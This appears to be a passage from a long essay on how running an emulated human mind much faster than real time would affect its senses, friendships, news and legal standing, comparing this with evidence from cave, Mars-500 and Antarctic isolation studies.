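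### Chips that run a thousand times faster than neurons

Electronic neurons can go far beyond that range. Engineers at Heidelberg University have built a series of chips called BrainScaleS, in which small analogue circuits stand in for neurons and synapses. A circuit's voltage rises when signals arrive and leaks away afterwards, as a living neuron's does. On the second generation of chips this happens about a thousand times faster, so a leak that takes ten milliseconds in a brain takes about ten microseconds.

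Myers's worry about timing applies more strongly to analogue chips than to ordinary software. An analogue chip doesn't work through a list of steps, so its designers have to speed up each process separately: the leak, the currents at the synapses, the pause after each firing, and the rules by which connections strengthen. No two circuits are made exactly alike, so some run a little faster than others. Engineers can measure and adjust them, but small differences remain.

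In 2019 Timo Wunderlich and colleagues reported that a prototype with 32 neurons had nevertheless learned to play a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. The network received the ball's position, and its output determined where the paddle moved. When it did well, the chip strengthened connections according to how closely one neuron's firing had followed another's. Myers thought this kind of timing-dependent learning would stop working at a different speed. Learning also made up for much of the difference between circuits, because the network adjusted its connections to suit its particular neurons.

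The chip also simulated the ball and paddle. A small processor beside the neurons calculated where the ball went and sent the result straight back to the network. With a physical ball and a camera, a shot that took one second to cross the table would have lasted nearly 17 minutes by the network's clock. Even simulating the ball on a desktop computer would have caused delays, because messages would have had to travel between the computer and the chip. Another experiment from Heidelberg used a model of the circuit that bees use to keep track of the way home. The model steered a virtual insect away from its nest and back, and the chip simulated the insect's surroundings as well.

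A network of 32 neurons is presumably too small to show whether speeding up a mind would drive it insane. But these experiments show that engineers can scale the timings together well enough for a network to learn, even on physical hardware with no master list of steps, where the complaint about timing was strongest. They also support Myers's other complaint, because the engineers had to give a network at k = 1,000 a world running at the same speed to get anything useful from it.

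### What a fast person would hear and see

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, pointed out in the comments that Myers seemed to be imagining a fast brain connected to a physical world that still ran at its usual pace. Myers later commented that programmers could set the simulation's timescale as they liked, but that this would spoil its inputs from outside. He was right, and the extent of the damage can be calculated.

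Suppose the emulated woman's simulated ears and eyes run at her own speed, and microphones and cameras pass on sound and light from the physical world as they arrive.

| Physical event | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tone of 440 Hz | 440 Hz | 220 Hz | 44 Hz | 0.44 Hz |
| A sound reaching one ear 0.5 ms before the other | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 5 ms | 0.5 s |
| An office lit at 500 lux | 500 lux | 250 lux | 50 lux | 0.5 lux |
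| A cup falling one metre | 0.45 s | 0.9 s | 4.5 s | 7.5 minutes |

The tone, the A that orchestras tune to, makes the air vibrate 440 times per clock second. At k = 10 she lives through ten subjective seconds in that time, so she gets 44 vibrations in each and hears a very low rumble. People hear from about 20 to 20,000 vibrations per second. At k = 1,000, even the highest sound people can hear falls to 20 vibrations per subjective second, the bottom of her range. She would be deaf to speech, music and almost everything else people listen to.

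Her sense of where sounds come from would fail earlier. People locate a sound partly by how much sooner it reaches the nearer ear, and because the head is small, the difference is never much more than about two thirds of a millisecond. At k = 2, a difference of half a millisecond would seem to her like a full millisecond, which is longer than any she has ever heard. Smaller differences would mislead her. If we treat the head as a sphere, a voice six degrees to the right reaches the right ear about 0.05 milliseconds early. At k = 10, that would seem like half a millisecond, and the voice would seem to come from about sixty degrees to the right.

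Light grows dimmer in proportion to k, because fewer photons reach her eyes in each subjective second. At k = 1,000, a well-lit office would look only a little brighter than a landscape under a full moon. Colours would not shift as pitch does, because the eye's receptors respond to each photon's energy rather than following its vibrations, but colour vision would fade in the dim light. Turning up the camera's gain would brighten the picture but not supply the missing photons. If a patch of wall normally sends 10,000 photons to her eye in a glance, the number varies by about 1% from one glance to the next. At k = 1,000 it sends ten, and the number varies by about 30%, so the wall would seem covered in flickering specks.

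Objects would also seem to fall under weaker gravity. Subjective time stretches by a factor of k, so apparent accelerations shrink by k squared, and at k = 10 the cup would fall as if gravity were a hundredth of its usual strength. She would see the cup coming but find it hard to catch, because a robot arm that needs half a clock second to reach it would take five subjective seconds. What she knows about throwing, catching and keeping her balance would be wrong.

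It would be worse to give her ears that run at ordinary speed and speed up only her brain. Different frequencies excite different places in the inner ear, so a 440 Hz tone would excite the nerve fibres that normally respond to 440 Hz. But those fibres also fire in time with the tone, and at k = 10 their pulses would reach the brain at the rhythm of a 44 Hz tone. The place and timing of the signals would then indicate different pitches. This is another case of uneven speedup, with the boundary between fast and slow parts now between the ear and the brain.

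An engineer could correct much of this before it reached her. Software can raise a sound's pitch without shortening it, shrink the delay between the ears, and brighten a picture. Larger lenses would collect more photons. At k = 10, the system could also store one clock second of sound and play it to her at its natural pitch over one subjective second. She would then hear nine subjective seconds of silence before the next second of sound.

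The system can repair the form of the sound, but it can't fill that silence with what comes next, because that sound doesn't exist yet. For her input to keep pace with her at k = 10, she would have to hear, one clock second after the start, what the microphone will pick up nine clock seconds later.

Recordings don't have this limit, and Shulman noted that fast minds could still exchange text, audio and video files with slow ones. At k = 10, she could watch an hour-long film in six clock minutes and it would look normal to her. Even at k = 1,000, she might not run out of new material, because the world produces far more of it than one person can take in. A thousand cameras recording in different places would produce about as many hours of video as she had hours to watch. But the recordings wouldn't respond to anything she did.

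Myers's comparison to a deprivation tank is therefore an exaggeration at low speeds. At k = 2, sounds would be an octave too low and the world rather dim, and people might well get used to it. By k = 1,000, an emulation with uncorrected live senses would be nearly deaf and half blind, and almost nothing she saw would move. Myers thought she would go mad. Any effect on her would come from her changed relation to the world. Whether she would go mad depends on how people bear monotony and isolation, and the evidence on that comes from people living at ordinary speed.

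### A body and a room at her own speed

The obvious remedy is to simulate her surroundings as well. Hallquist complained that Myers had missed the parts of the roadmap that cover this, and he had a point. Sandberg and Bostrom give separate chapters to simulating a body and an environment. In both, they distinguish an adequate simulation, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which the emulated person could hardly tell from a real body or environment.

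They thought that in 2008 the software behind 3D games could already produce an environment adequate for testing. They share some of Myers's concern about the long term. A person might adapt to a merely adequate world but would probably find it confining or understimulating, so an emulation's mental health might depend on a convincing one. Such a world would not have to be accurate in every detail. In one experiment they cite, people failed to notice objects changing length by 20% when they weren't paying direct attention, and by 3% when they were.

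Simulating the environment takes little computation compared with simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations per second. A brain modelled as a network of simple spiking neurons would take about a million trillion, and one with more detailed neurons ten thousand times as many. If the environment needs 500 trillion, it adds about 0.05 per cent to the computation for even the simpler brain. They note that a slower emulation would need a slower environment, which would divide the computing demands by the same factor. Speeding both up by a factor of k multiplies both demands by k, so the environment's share stays the same.

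This answers Myers's demand for a model of the whole universe, because the simulation only has to produce what reaches her senses. It can leave out details of the moon until she looks through a telescope. Some sensations would be hard to simulate well. The roadmap found no work on smell or taste in virtual reality, and warned that a plausible meal might need a particularly detailed model of what happens in the mouth. Simple actions such as standing up depend on a close exchange between nerves and muscles, so a new emulation might have to learn how to use its body.

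Myers had also asked how anyone could understand a brain apart from hormones and the rest of the body's chemistry. The roadmap briefly suggests that simple models of nutrients and hormones could give a realistic response to hunger and eating, but it says little about mood, stress or sleep. Neglecting those could easily make an emulation anxious or emotionally flat in a way the original person never was. As with other faulty copies, the difference would come from the copying rather than the speed.

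Another commenter pointed out that better graphics won't be enough, because a person's surroundings include other people with working brains of their own. A few hundred trillion calculations per second might give the woman rain on the window and the smell of coffee, but each companion at her speed would need another emulated brain, which would take roughly as much computing power as hers. Without companions, she could be alone in a realistic room.

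## One fast person among slow friends

An emulation in a simulated room could still call her old friends, who would all be living at k = 1. The best-known picture of such a friendship is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the roadmap, and Milan quotes it in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagines a mind running at k = 10,000 whose biological friend drops a teacup. The cup sinks towards the carpet for "several hours" while the friend slowly begins to look alarmed. In that time the fast mind can order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

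The wait would be shorter than three hours. A cup dropped from 0.8 metres takes √(2 × 0.8 / 9.81), or about 0.4 seconds, to reach the floor. At k = 10,000, that is about 67 subjective minutes. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the cup would have to drop from nearly six metres, or the mind would have to run at about k = 27,000. If the friend takes a quarter of a second to react, his face doesn't change for the first 42 subjective minutes.

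This slip does not weaken Bostrom's argument, and his other figures are correct. He says a mind at k = 10,000 could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A ten-hour book would take 3.6 clock seconds, and four clock hours contain about four and a half subjective years, which is enough for a thesis if she needs nothing from anyone. But if her supervisor took a clock week to comment on a draft, she would wait 192 subjective years.

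According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thinks such a mind might partly cope by being very tiny or virtual. A tiny body helps because, as Sandberg (2018) notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, the response time of many physical devices is proportional to their length. A body a thousandth of the usual height could therefore pick up a tiny cup in roughly a thousandth of the time. A virtual body can move at any speed the computer allows, but neither kind of body would make the friend any quicker.

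### Henson's case for a simulated world

Keith Henson, an early campaigner for settlements in space, also concludes that fast minds will live in simulations. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he argues that people would want to speed up because intelligence attracts partners and thinking quickly is part of seeming intelligent. They would try to think a little faster than whoever they wanted to impress, and the competition would drive everyone to the limit of the hardware. But the faster they thought, the slower the world would seem. Even at a modest speedup, moving would feel like wading through molasses, so anyone who wanted a large speedup would probably need a simulated environment to match.

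The part about courtship is weak. A suitor at k = 1,000 would wait hours for each reply from someone at k = 1, and it is hard to impress a person who can't follow what you say. The part about molasses is stronger, because a robot arm that was already too slow for her at k = 10 would seem a hundred times slower at k = 1,000.

A reader of Henson's article objected that Magellan's backers didn't spend three years just waiting for his ships to return. They got on with other things, and a fast mind could run a thousand projects at once. This is a good answer to boredom, and Bostrom's fast mind does much the same when it reads papers. But a fast person would still need somewhere to spend the time while she waited. A simulated world can provide that, though it can't provide the particular people she knew.

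### One clock week at three speeds

Suppose the woman has Sunday lunch with her old friend Tom, at his speed, and they agree to meet again the following Sunday. She then goes back to running fast and stays in touch with him by phone and letter. Each exchange on the phone takes Tom ten clock seconds, four to hear her question at a pace he can follow and six to answer it. He writes to her once a day and gives her a total of one hour of his attention each day. Her newspaper publishes 150 stories a day. These figures are invented, but they are plausible for a fairly devoted friend and an ordinary newspaper.

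| In her subjective time | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a spoken reply | 10 seconds | 1 min 40 s | 2 h 47 min | 28 hours |
| Gap between Tom's messages | 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Tom's attention per year | 365 hours | 37 hours | 22 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Newspaper stories per year | 55,000 | 5,500 | 55 | 5 or 6 |
| Time lived between lunches | 1 week | 10 weeks | 19 years | 192 years |

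Tom lives one week between lunches in every column.

At k = 10, she is like a friend back from a summer abroad, with plenty to tell him, and he can catch up over the meal. At k = 1,000, she lives through 11 months while Tom sleeps on Sunday night, and his first message reaches her after 2.7 of her years. At k = 10,000, she has lived another eighty years by Wednesday morning.

### How the friendship fails

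Live conversation is the first thing the fast person loses. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes people as organisms adapted to a certain range of latency, the delay between doing something and perceiving its result. Henson takes two subjective seconds as the longest round-trip delay at which talk still feels like a telephone call. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between one speaker and the next. At k = 10, that pause alone lasts two subjective seconds, and Tom's six-second answer then takes a minute to hear. Tom would seem like a very slow speaker at k = 2, but by k = 10 most people would probably rather write.

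Friendship by letter survives much higher speeds, because a letter only has to arrive while its subject still matters. If one of her worries lasts for a subjective time L, and Tom takes a clock time d to reply, his reply comes too late when

k > L / d.

Tom replies once a day. If k is above 7, his advice about an exam she is dreading next week arrives after the exam. If k is above 730, his sympathy over a two-year divorce arrives after the divorce is over. If k is above about 29,000, she waits longer than an ordinary lifetime for any reply.

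Tom could raise these limits by answering sooner. If he answered every message within ten seconds, day and night, she would get nearly nine replies per subjective day at k = 1,000, which is more than most friends send. A friend could therefore keep up a correspondence even at this speed, but he would have to give up sleep and work to do it. If Tom instead gave her an hour of attention each calendar day, she would get 22 minutes of it per subjective year.

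Tom has the opposite problem, because if his sped-up friend writes one letter every subjective day, he receives a thousand each clock day, or one every 86 seconds. She could easily feel neglected even if he spends an hour a day on her, because he would still be far behind on her letters.

When they meet again, she has lived nineteen more years, and how those years changed her is a duration effect. The relational effect is that Tom is exactly as he was and wants to pick up a conversation that she has to look up in her diary. If he had lived those years too, he would also have changed, and they could have got used to each other's changes.

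### Who has the stale news

The prediction that a fast person will find all news stale could mean that she runs out of news or that the news she hears is out of date.

She can run short of news. If she likes to read twenty stories per subjective day, a newspaper that prints 150 a day is enough only up to k = 7.5. A thousand such newspapers would keep her supplied up to k = 7,500 if no two ran the same story, though many of the stories would be about places she had never heard of. She still would not learn any sooner how a story ended. At k = 1,000, a six-week election campaign lasts 115 subjective years. If the results then come in once a clock second, she gets one every 17 subjective minutes, but an eight-hour count lasts 11 subjective months.

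A story therefore starts to drag when its developments come less often than she wants to check on it. If she checks once a subjective day, a story with ten developments per clock day starts to drag once k passes 10, and one with a development every minute once k passes 1,440. More sources give her more to read but don't help her find out what happens next.

At higher speeds she would also struggle to get the news. The LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* puts the typical delay in communicating around the world at 200 to 300 milliseconds. To her, this would last three to five minutes at k = 1,000 and up to 50 minutes at k = 10,000. At k = 1,000,000, according to the post, a distant website would take a subjective day or two to reach, so she could browse only by keeping a copy of most of the internet nearby. Downloading the copy would also be slow, because her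 connection would carry only a millionth as much data per subjective second.

Such a copy would stay accurate for a surprisingly long time. If she made it one clock day ago, then at k = 1,000 she has been using it for 2.7 years, but the world has had only a day to change. Her knowledge of Tom lasts equally well, whereas his knowledge of her goes out of date sooner.

| A message one clock day old, at k = 1,000 | Age in the reader's time | Time the writer has lived since |
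|---|---|---|
| Tom's message, read by her | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| Her message, read by Tom | 1 day | 2.7 years |

She waits years for news of Tom, though it is nearly up to date when it comes. News of her never takes long to reach Tom, but it is out of date by the time he reads it. At their second lunch, he may ask about an exam she sat nineteen years ago by her own clock.

How soon Tom's knowledge of her goes out of date depends on how quickly the thing he knows about changes. If her moods last a subjective day, a message one clock day old is a poor guide to her mood at any speed above k = 1. If she moves house every five subjective years, the same message probably gives the right address up to about k = 1,800. Her knowledge of Tom suffers mainly because she forgets. After 2.7 subjective years she may not remember the joke he is still laughing at, although she can reread it.

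### How isolation sets in

She could still have human contact after losing Tom. If N people each write to her once a clock day, she gets N/k letters per subjective day. With fifty correspondents, she gets less than one letter a day once k exceeds 50. A popular author with 10,000 readers writing to her could still get one every day at k = 10,000, but each reader would write only once every 27 years by her count, so none of them would know her well.

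She may also stop asking people for things. Sandberg argues that a relationship requires people to respond meaningfully to each other, and that the slowest participant sets the pace. Fast systems therefore have a reason to talk mostly to other fast systems. He points to organisations that sideline people who are slow to respond, and to engineers who minimise requests to the slow parts of a machine.

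Suppose Tom could answer a question in one clock minute, and she could work out the answer alone in one subjective hour. Asking Tom is quicker for her below k = 60. Above that speed, she saves time by working it out herself, and each time she does, they have one less reason to talk. She could become isolated this way without falling out with anyone. If she is the only person sped up, she has no other fast people to talk to instead.

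The LessWrong post on the speed of thought relative to the speed of communication suggests how she might also become strange. It argues that when groups come up with new ideas faster than the ideas can travel, their cultures and languages drift apart, as they did for most of history. The argument is about groups, but something similar could happen to one person. After nineteen years of mostly talking to herself, she might write in a private shorthand full of jokes that Tom couldn't follow. He might call that strange, but it would be poor evidence that anything had gone wrong with her mind.

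### A right to run in real time

Perhaps an emulation should have legal protection against being shut out of society by its speed. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Anders Sandberg, in a talk in New York, asked whether human emulations have "time-rate rights", meaning a right to live in real time so that they can interact properly with people outside the computer.

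Sandberg (2014) makes the argument behind it in *Ethics of brain emulations*. Social life and meaningful relationships depend on interaction, which a large difference in speed makes difficult or impossible. Human rights usually depend on dealings with other people and institutions, so emulations need access to real-time interaction to enjoy those rights. Sandberg adds that contact within a virtual world is not enough. Events in the physical world can affect the virtual one far more than the reverse, so emulations confined to it would not be equal citizens of the wider society.

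Legal time limits show why institutions matter here. If the police may hold a suspect for one clock day, an emulation at k = 1,000 spends 2.7 subjective years in the cell. If the law allows 28 days for an appeal, an emulation at k = 0.001 has only 40 subjective minutes to prepare one. Sandberg's argument also applies to slow emulations, since society can move too fast for them to take part.

In *Random Rights Are Bad*, Robin Hanson objects that rights limit people's options. He compares the proposal to a law requiring every restaurant to provide waiters and tablecloths, which would put food trucks out of business. Because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, a life at k = 0.001 costs about a thousandth as much as one at k = 1. If the law required the faster life, many emulations who would have accepted the slower one might never exist. He also thinks Sandberg's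 reasoning would justify forbidding people to live in remote places or refuse a smartphone.

Several of Hanson's readers replied that a person can waive a right. For example, you can choose to live on a remote island, even though nobody may force you to. This seems to answer the point about remote places. It only partly answers the point about cost, because somebody would still have to pay for the faster hardware if a slow emulation later decided to use her right.

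Hanson's worry about cost is much weaker for the woman at k = 1,000, since a machine that can run her at that speed can usually also run her at k = 1. She needs control over the setting. If her employer controls it and keeps her at k = 1,000 for a clock week, she lives through nineteen years without ordinary contact with anyone she knows. A right to real time would let her refuse to be run at that speed.

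### What it costs to slow down

If she controls her speed, she could slow down whenever she wanted company. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to change speed by moving to different hardware. One reader of the LessWrong post similarly suggested that anyone bored with watching a bullet cross a room could sleep for a few milliseconds.

As long as computing cost is proportional to speed, two subjective hours at lunch cost about as much as any other two hours of her life. But AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that the machine must store her whole brain however slowly it runs, so slowing down saves little once memory makes up most of the cost. On the data-centre machine that djbinder priced at $40,000 per clock hour, memory determines how many processors she needs. If she slowed from k = 5 to k = 1 and the rent stayed the same, each subjective hour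 would cost $40,000 instead of $8,000, and a two-hour lunch with Tom would cost $80,000.

She also gives up time. At k = 1,000, she could have lived 83 days by the end of that lunch. Whether she has lost them depends on what limits her life. She has only postponed them if her money or her mind will last for a fixed number of subjective years, but she has lost them if she has a deadline by the clock or a rival who is still running at k = 1,000. Sandberg observes that wasting an interval becomes more serious when people can do more in it, and that they find missed opportunities stressful, so Tom might notice that she is impatient.

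Slowing down for lunch lets them talk normally, but it doesn't shorten the time she lives through between lunches. If she returns to k = 1,000 as soon as Tom leaves, she still lives nineteen years before she sees him again. To keep the gap to ten weeks, she has to average k = 10 over the whole week. She could do this by running at k = 1,000 for about 14 minutes each clock day and having an operator pause her for the rest. She would then seem to Tom like a friend who had been away for the summer, but she would have given up nearly all of the extra time her speed gave her.

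## People cut off from their contemporaries at ordinary mental speed

By her second lunch with Tom, the woman at k = 1,000 has run fast for nineteen subjective years and has spent nearly all of them out of touch with the people she knew. If she has changed for the worse, either the speed or the isolation could be the reason. None of the comparisons so far includes someone equally isolated whose brain runs at its usual pace. Cave explorers, polar crews and prisoners come close. They thought no faster than the people at home, so speed played no part in whatever isolation did to them.

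### A year that takes a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen discusses a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. The door opens once a day, and two people can live inside for a full year while one day passes outside, so k = 365. The heroes use the room to train for fights, and Branwen asks what people would do with one on Earth.

The chamber speeds up everything in it by the same factor, from the occupants' thoughts to their watches and the spoiling of their food, so this is a uniform speedup of a very small world. By Hutter's argument, if a year in the chamber would drive somebody mad, so would a year in an ordinary locked room with the same contents. Psychologists can study people in conditions similar to that locked room.

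Branwen expects the year to be miserable, and compares the chamber to a prison stricter than any real one. The occupants can't leave early, send a message or fetch anything they forgot to pack. If one of them falls ill, only the other can treat them. All their food has to keep for a year, because there is no sun or soil to grow more. A scientist whose hard drive fails in the first week could lose the whole year's work. Even a well-equipped scientist would lack critics, and Branwen argues that people who never have to explain their research to outsiders pursue ideas that lead nowhere, make small but fatal mistakes and reinvent what another field already knows. A larger group would help, but its members can still persuade each other of things that are wrong.

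Someone who studied in the chamber for ten years would also come out ten years older, though only ten days would have passed for everyone else. The chamber changes when people live their years relative to others, not how many years they get, so Branwen thinks it would mostly appeal to those racing against competitors, such as hedge funds and software companies.

Branwen argues that an emulation is better off than a person in the chamber in four ways. It can communicate with the outside world, if slowly, and can work on something else or drop to real time while it waits. It relies on the world's existing power stations and factories, so it doesn't have to live on supplies it brought with it. It can use outside resources and change itself in ways a human body doesn't allow. It also doesn't age. Branwen suspects that people who doubt the value of a fast mind are picturing someone trapped in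 the chamber.

That is a good reply to doubts about how much a fast mind could get done, but it is less reassuring about how the mind would feel. The slow link does help. At k = 365, a friend who normally answers within an hour would answer within 15 subjective days, whereas a person in the chamber might wait most of a year. But freedom from ageing could make things worse. Few people would spend forty years in the chamber, because they would come out old. An emulation could spend forty years out of touch without ageing as a sign that it was time to stop.

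### The twin who comes home younger

Branwen calls the chamber a reverse twin paradox. In the original, from the theory of relativity, one twin flies to a star and comes back to find that the other has aged more. Take a star four light years away and a ship that flies at 80% of the speed of light. The round trip lasts ten years by clocks on Earth. By the ship's clocks it lasts

10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 years.

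The traveller's thoughts slow down along with her watch, so nothing on board seems slow to her. She has run at k = 0.6 relative to Earth's clocks.

If her brother sends a message every year, the travelling twin receives only one during her three-year outward flight, because the signals have to catch up with the ship. She receives the other nine during the three-year flight home. On the way out, each twin looking through a telescope would also see the other moving at a third of normal speed. This mutual slowing never happens between an emulation and her friend Tom. At k = 1,000, he looks slow to her, but she looks fast to him.

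What the absent person finds on coming home depends on how much time each side has lived.

| Who has been away | Time they have lived | Time their friends have lived |
|---|---|---|
| The travelling twin | 6 years | 10 years |
| A prisoner with a ten-year sentence | 10 years | 10 years |
| Somebody who used the chamber ten days running | 10 years | 10 days |
| The woman at k = 1,000 | 19 years | 1 week |

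A prisoner released after ten years has to catch up on other people's marriages, deaths and new phones, whereas the woman whose mind ran faster returns to a world that has hardly changed. No real person has made that kind of return, so we can learn something about her years away from studies of isolated people, but very little about her coming back.

### Alone underground

In 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre spent about two months alone in an icy cave in the Alps, without a clock or daylight. He called the surface whenever he woke, ate or went to sleep, according to Gizmodo's *An experiment that tested a man's tolerance for isolation*. IFLScience's *The man who went into a cave* quotes him as saying he came out feeling like "a half-crazed, disjointed marionette".

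Siffre's sense of time had changed, although his brain had not been sped up or slowed down by anyone. *Expedition Cognition* (Mogilever, Zuccarelli and colleagues, 2018), a review of research in caves, summarises tests on him and on another solitary caver, Mairetet, who stayed down for 174 days. Both men could still count out a minute about as well as before. But when they estimated the hours since they woke or last ate, their guesses were about 45% too low, so ten hours seemed like five and a half. A separate report on Mairetet found that he counted out a minute faster in the cave but reacted more slowly, and a simple change in brain speed is hard to reconcile with both results. A fast emulation might complain that she had lost her sense of how long things took, but solitude can cause the same loss at k = 1.

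Siffre went underground again in 1972, in a warmer and more comfortable cave in Texas. After two months he became severely depressed. His cycle of sleeping and waking varied between 18 and 52 hours. He had spent days watching a mouse raid his food, and when he tried to catch it for company, he killed it by accident.

Siffre's experience is limited evidence of how a fast mind would feel, because he was one man with electrodes attached to his head, trying to live on a 48-hour day. Mogilever and colleagues list about a dozen other solitary stays between the 1960s and the 1990s, most of them two to six months long. The researchers were studying body clocks, so they recorded temperature, urine and sleep but left little evidence about loneliness, and they had no comparison groups. Even their main finding, that people without clocks drift towards a day of nearly 25 hours, depended partly on the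 bright lamps the cavers used. One woman who had spent three months alone later killed herself, and the reviewers say nobody can tell whether the cave had anything to do with it.

Other people have managed much longer. Hermitary's *500 Days Alone in a Cave* describes the Spanish athlete Beatriz Flamini, who chose to live underground for 500 days with books, art supplies and almost no contact with anyone. She wanted to set a record, and she liked being alone. Hers is also a single, unusual case, but it counts against the idea that a year of solitude must break a person.

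### Forty days with fourteen others

In March 2021, fifteen people entered the Lombrives cave in the French Pyrenees for a project called Deep Time and stayed for 40 days without clocks, daylight or news from outside. MPR News' *Out of the cave* (2021) reports that when the organisers came to fetch them, most of the group thought about 30 days had passed, and one person thought 23.

The explanation may be that the group counted days by the number of times they had slept, and they had slept less often than people outside. Gabel, Delaunay and colleagues tracked 14 of the cavers with wrist monitors and reported the results in an abstract for the *34th Annual Meeting of the Society for Light Treatment and Biological Rhythms*. On average, the cavers went through about 29 sleep-wake cycles in the 40 days, each lasting nearly 32 hours. They were awake 64% of the time in the cave, compared with 65%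 before they went in. A person who counts 29 sleeps will naturally guess that about 30 days have passed.

The cavers seem to have coped well. Two thirds wanted to stay longer to finish projects they had started together. One woman said the stay had been like pressing pause. A maths teacher had sudden, strong urges to leave but stayed. The group found it hard to organise anything because nobody could name a time to meet.

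Deep Time and Siffre's experiments both involved volunteers in cold caves without clocks. The Deep Time group had each other for company and mostly came out smiling, but they left after 40 days, whereas Siffre's depression in Texas set in after two months. The group also had more to do. *Ultrasound assessments of organs and blood vessels before and after 40 days* describes a cavern of several thousand cubic metres, with the beds about 800 metres from the living area, two-hour trips to fetch water and eight-hour expeditions to explore. Exercise and novelty may explain some of the difference in mood.

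### Six men and a slow line to Earth

Mars-500 was a much longer test of people isolated as a group. In June 2010 six healthy men, with an average age of 32, shut themselves into a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, as long as a return trip to Mars. They had 550 cubic metres of living space and worked a five-day week of maintenance, experiments and exercise. Between days 54 and 470, their messages to and from mission control took as long to arrive as they would on a real flight.

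Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, gave the six men weekly questionnaires on mood, stress and conflict, and recorded their sleep throughout. Nobody dropped out, and on average the crew reported little distress, but only two men showed neither distress nor disturbed sleep. One man reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, though they amounted to mild or moderate depression in only eight of 74 weeks. Another slept worse and worse, averaged six and a half hours a night and made most of the crew's errors on a test of alertness. Two others slept at odd times.

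Even that may be too optimistic. Before the mission, the men took a test of how much people skew their answers to make a good impression. The man who reported depression scored 25 out of 100, while the other five scored between 56 and 81, so he may have been the unhappiest of the crew or just more candid than the others.

The delayed messages seem the closest parallel in this research to a fast mind's trouble with slow friends. A radio signal can take about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an answer from Earth can take three quarters of an hour. At about k = 264, the woman would wait that long for one of Tom's ten-second replies. The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with each other, which might suggest people get on better with those who share their pace.

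The crew's conflicts with mission control are weak evidence that the communication delay caused friction. Mission control gave the orders, and people quarrel with their bosses even without a delay. The timing doesn't fit well either. The crew reported 23 of these conflicts before the month around the simulated landing, six during it and 12 afterwards, although the delay lasted for most of the return trip. Two men accounted for 85% of all the conflicts.

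Delay also reproduces only part of what a fast person would go through. It spoils conversation but doesn't make letters rarer. A wife who wrote every day would have sent 520 letters, each arriving somewhat late, and would have lived through the same 520 days as her husband. At k = 264, a daily letter from Tom would reach the woman once every nine subjective months.

The two men with unusual sleep patterns may be more instructive. One drifted onto a day of almost exactly 25 hours, so he lived about 500 of his own days during the 520-day mission, and every few weeks his night fell in the middle of everyone else's day. The other took long daytime naps. For a fifth of the mission, at least one of the two was asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or the reverse. After the mission, Basner and colleagues asked each man which two crewmates he had talked to most. Nobody named the napper, and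 few named the man with the 25-hour day. The researchers think the mismatched hours were probably one reason.

These men differed from their companions in schedule rather than in mental speed. Still, a mismatch of about 4% in day length seems to have been enough to push a man to the edge of a group of six, which is clearly a relational effect. Neither man reported unhappiness about it, although one had scored among the highest on the test for making a good impression.

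### Antarctic winters and the brain

Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica live in small groups that nobody can reach for months. Alexander Stahn and colleagues studied five men and four women who spent 14 months at the German station Neumayer III, including nine months in isolation. They scanned the crew's brains before and after the stay. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain* (2019) reports that the dentate gyrus had shrunk compared with that of nine people who stayed at home. This part of the hippocampus helps people form memories and find their way around. Stahn put the average loss at about 7%, which he called really big for the brain, in a comment reprinted in Penn Today's *Antarctic study shows isolation, monotony may change human brain*.

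Within three months, the crew's blood also contained less of a protein that helps nerve cells grow, and the level was still low six weeks after they left. People usually get better at a mental test with repetition, but the crew members who had lost the most brain volume improved the least. Stahn urged caution about the results because the study included only nine people.

Roalf, Basner and colleagues (2025), in *Transient gray matter decline during antarctic isolation*, have since scanned 25 people from two winter crews who stayed an average of 12.7 months at Concordia, a French-Italian station high on the ice sheet. *Brain scans reveal changes due to exposure to extreme conditions* (The Week, 2025) reports that they came back with less white matter, and with less grey matter in several regions including the hippocampus, than 25 people who had not gone. Most of the loss had reversed when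 the researchers scanned them again about half a year later, according to *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains* (Horvath, 2025). Crew members who slept better or who exercised lost less.

Neither crew's brains had run at an unusual speed, and both crews had company. So about a year out of the ordinary world can measurably change the brain without any speedup, and the change can fade once the person returns. A shrunken dentate gyrus is much less severe than the madness Myers predicted, and it is less clear whether it matters much to the person. In *Exercise in Isolation*, isolated crews showed no significant change in mental performance, and their scores tended to rise by about a third as they learned the tests. *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* found no decline in a high-altitude Antarctic crew either, though that study had no comparison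 group and no scores from before the expedition.

An emulation might not have a dentate gyrus that can shrink. If her makers copied the connections between neurons but left out growth proteins and the birth of new cells, a year alone could not harm her in this way, though she might still be lonely.

### Cold, boredom and locked doors

None of these people were only isolated. They were also cold, cramped, bored or short of daylight, and some could not leave.

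| | Company | Living space | Daylight and clocks | Contact with outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siffre, 1962 | None | Icy cave | Neither | Calls about meals and sleep | Volunteer |
| Deep Time | 14 others | Large cave | Neither | None | Volunteers |
| Mars-500 | 5 others | 550 cubic metres | Clocks only | Delayed messages | Volunteers, free to quit |
| Antarctic winter | Small crew | Research station | Clocks, very little winter daylight | Limited | Volunteers, unable to leave in winter |
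| Solitary confinement | None | Cell | Varies | Little | Forced |

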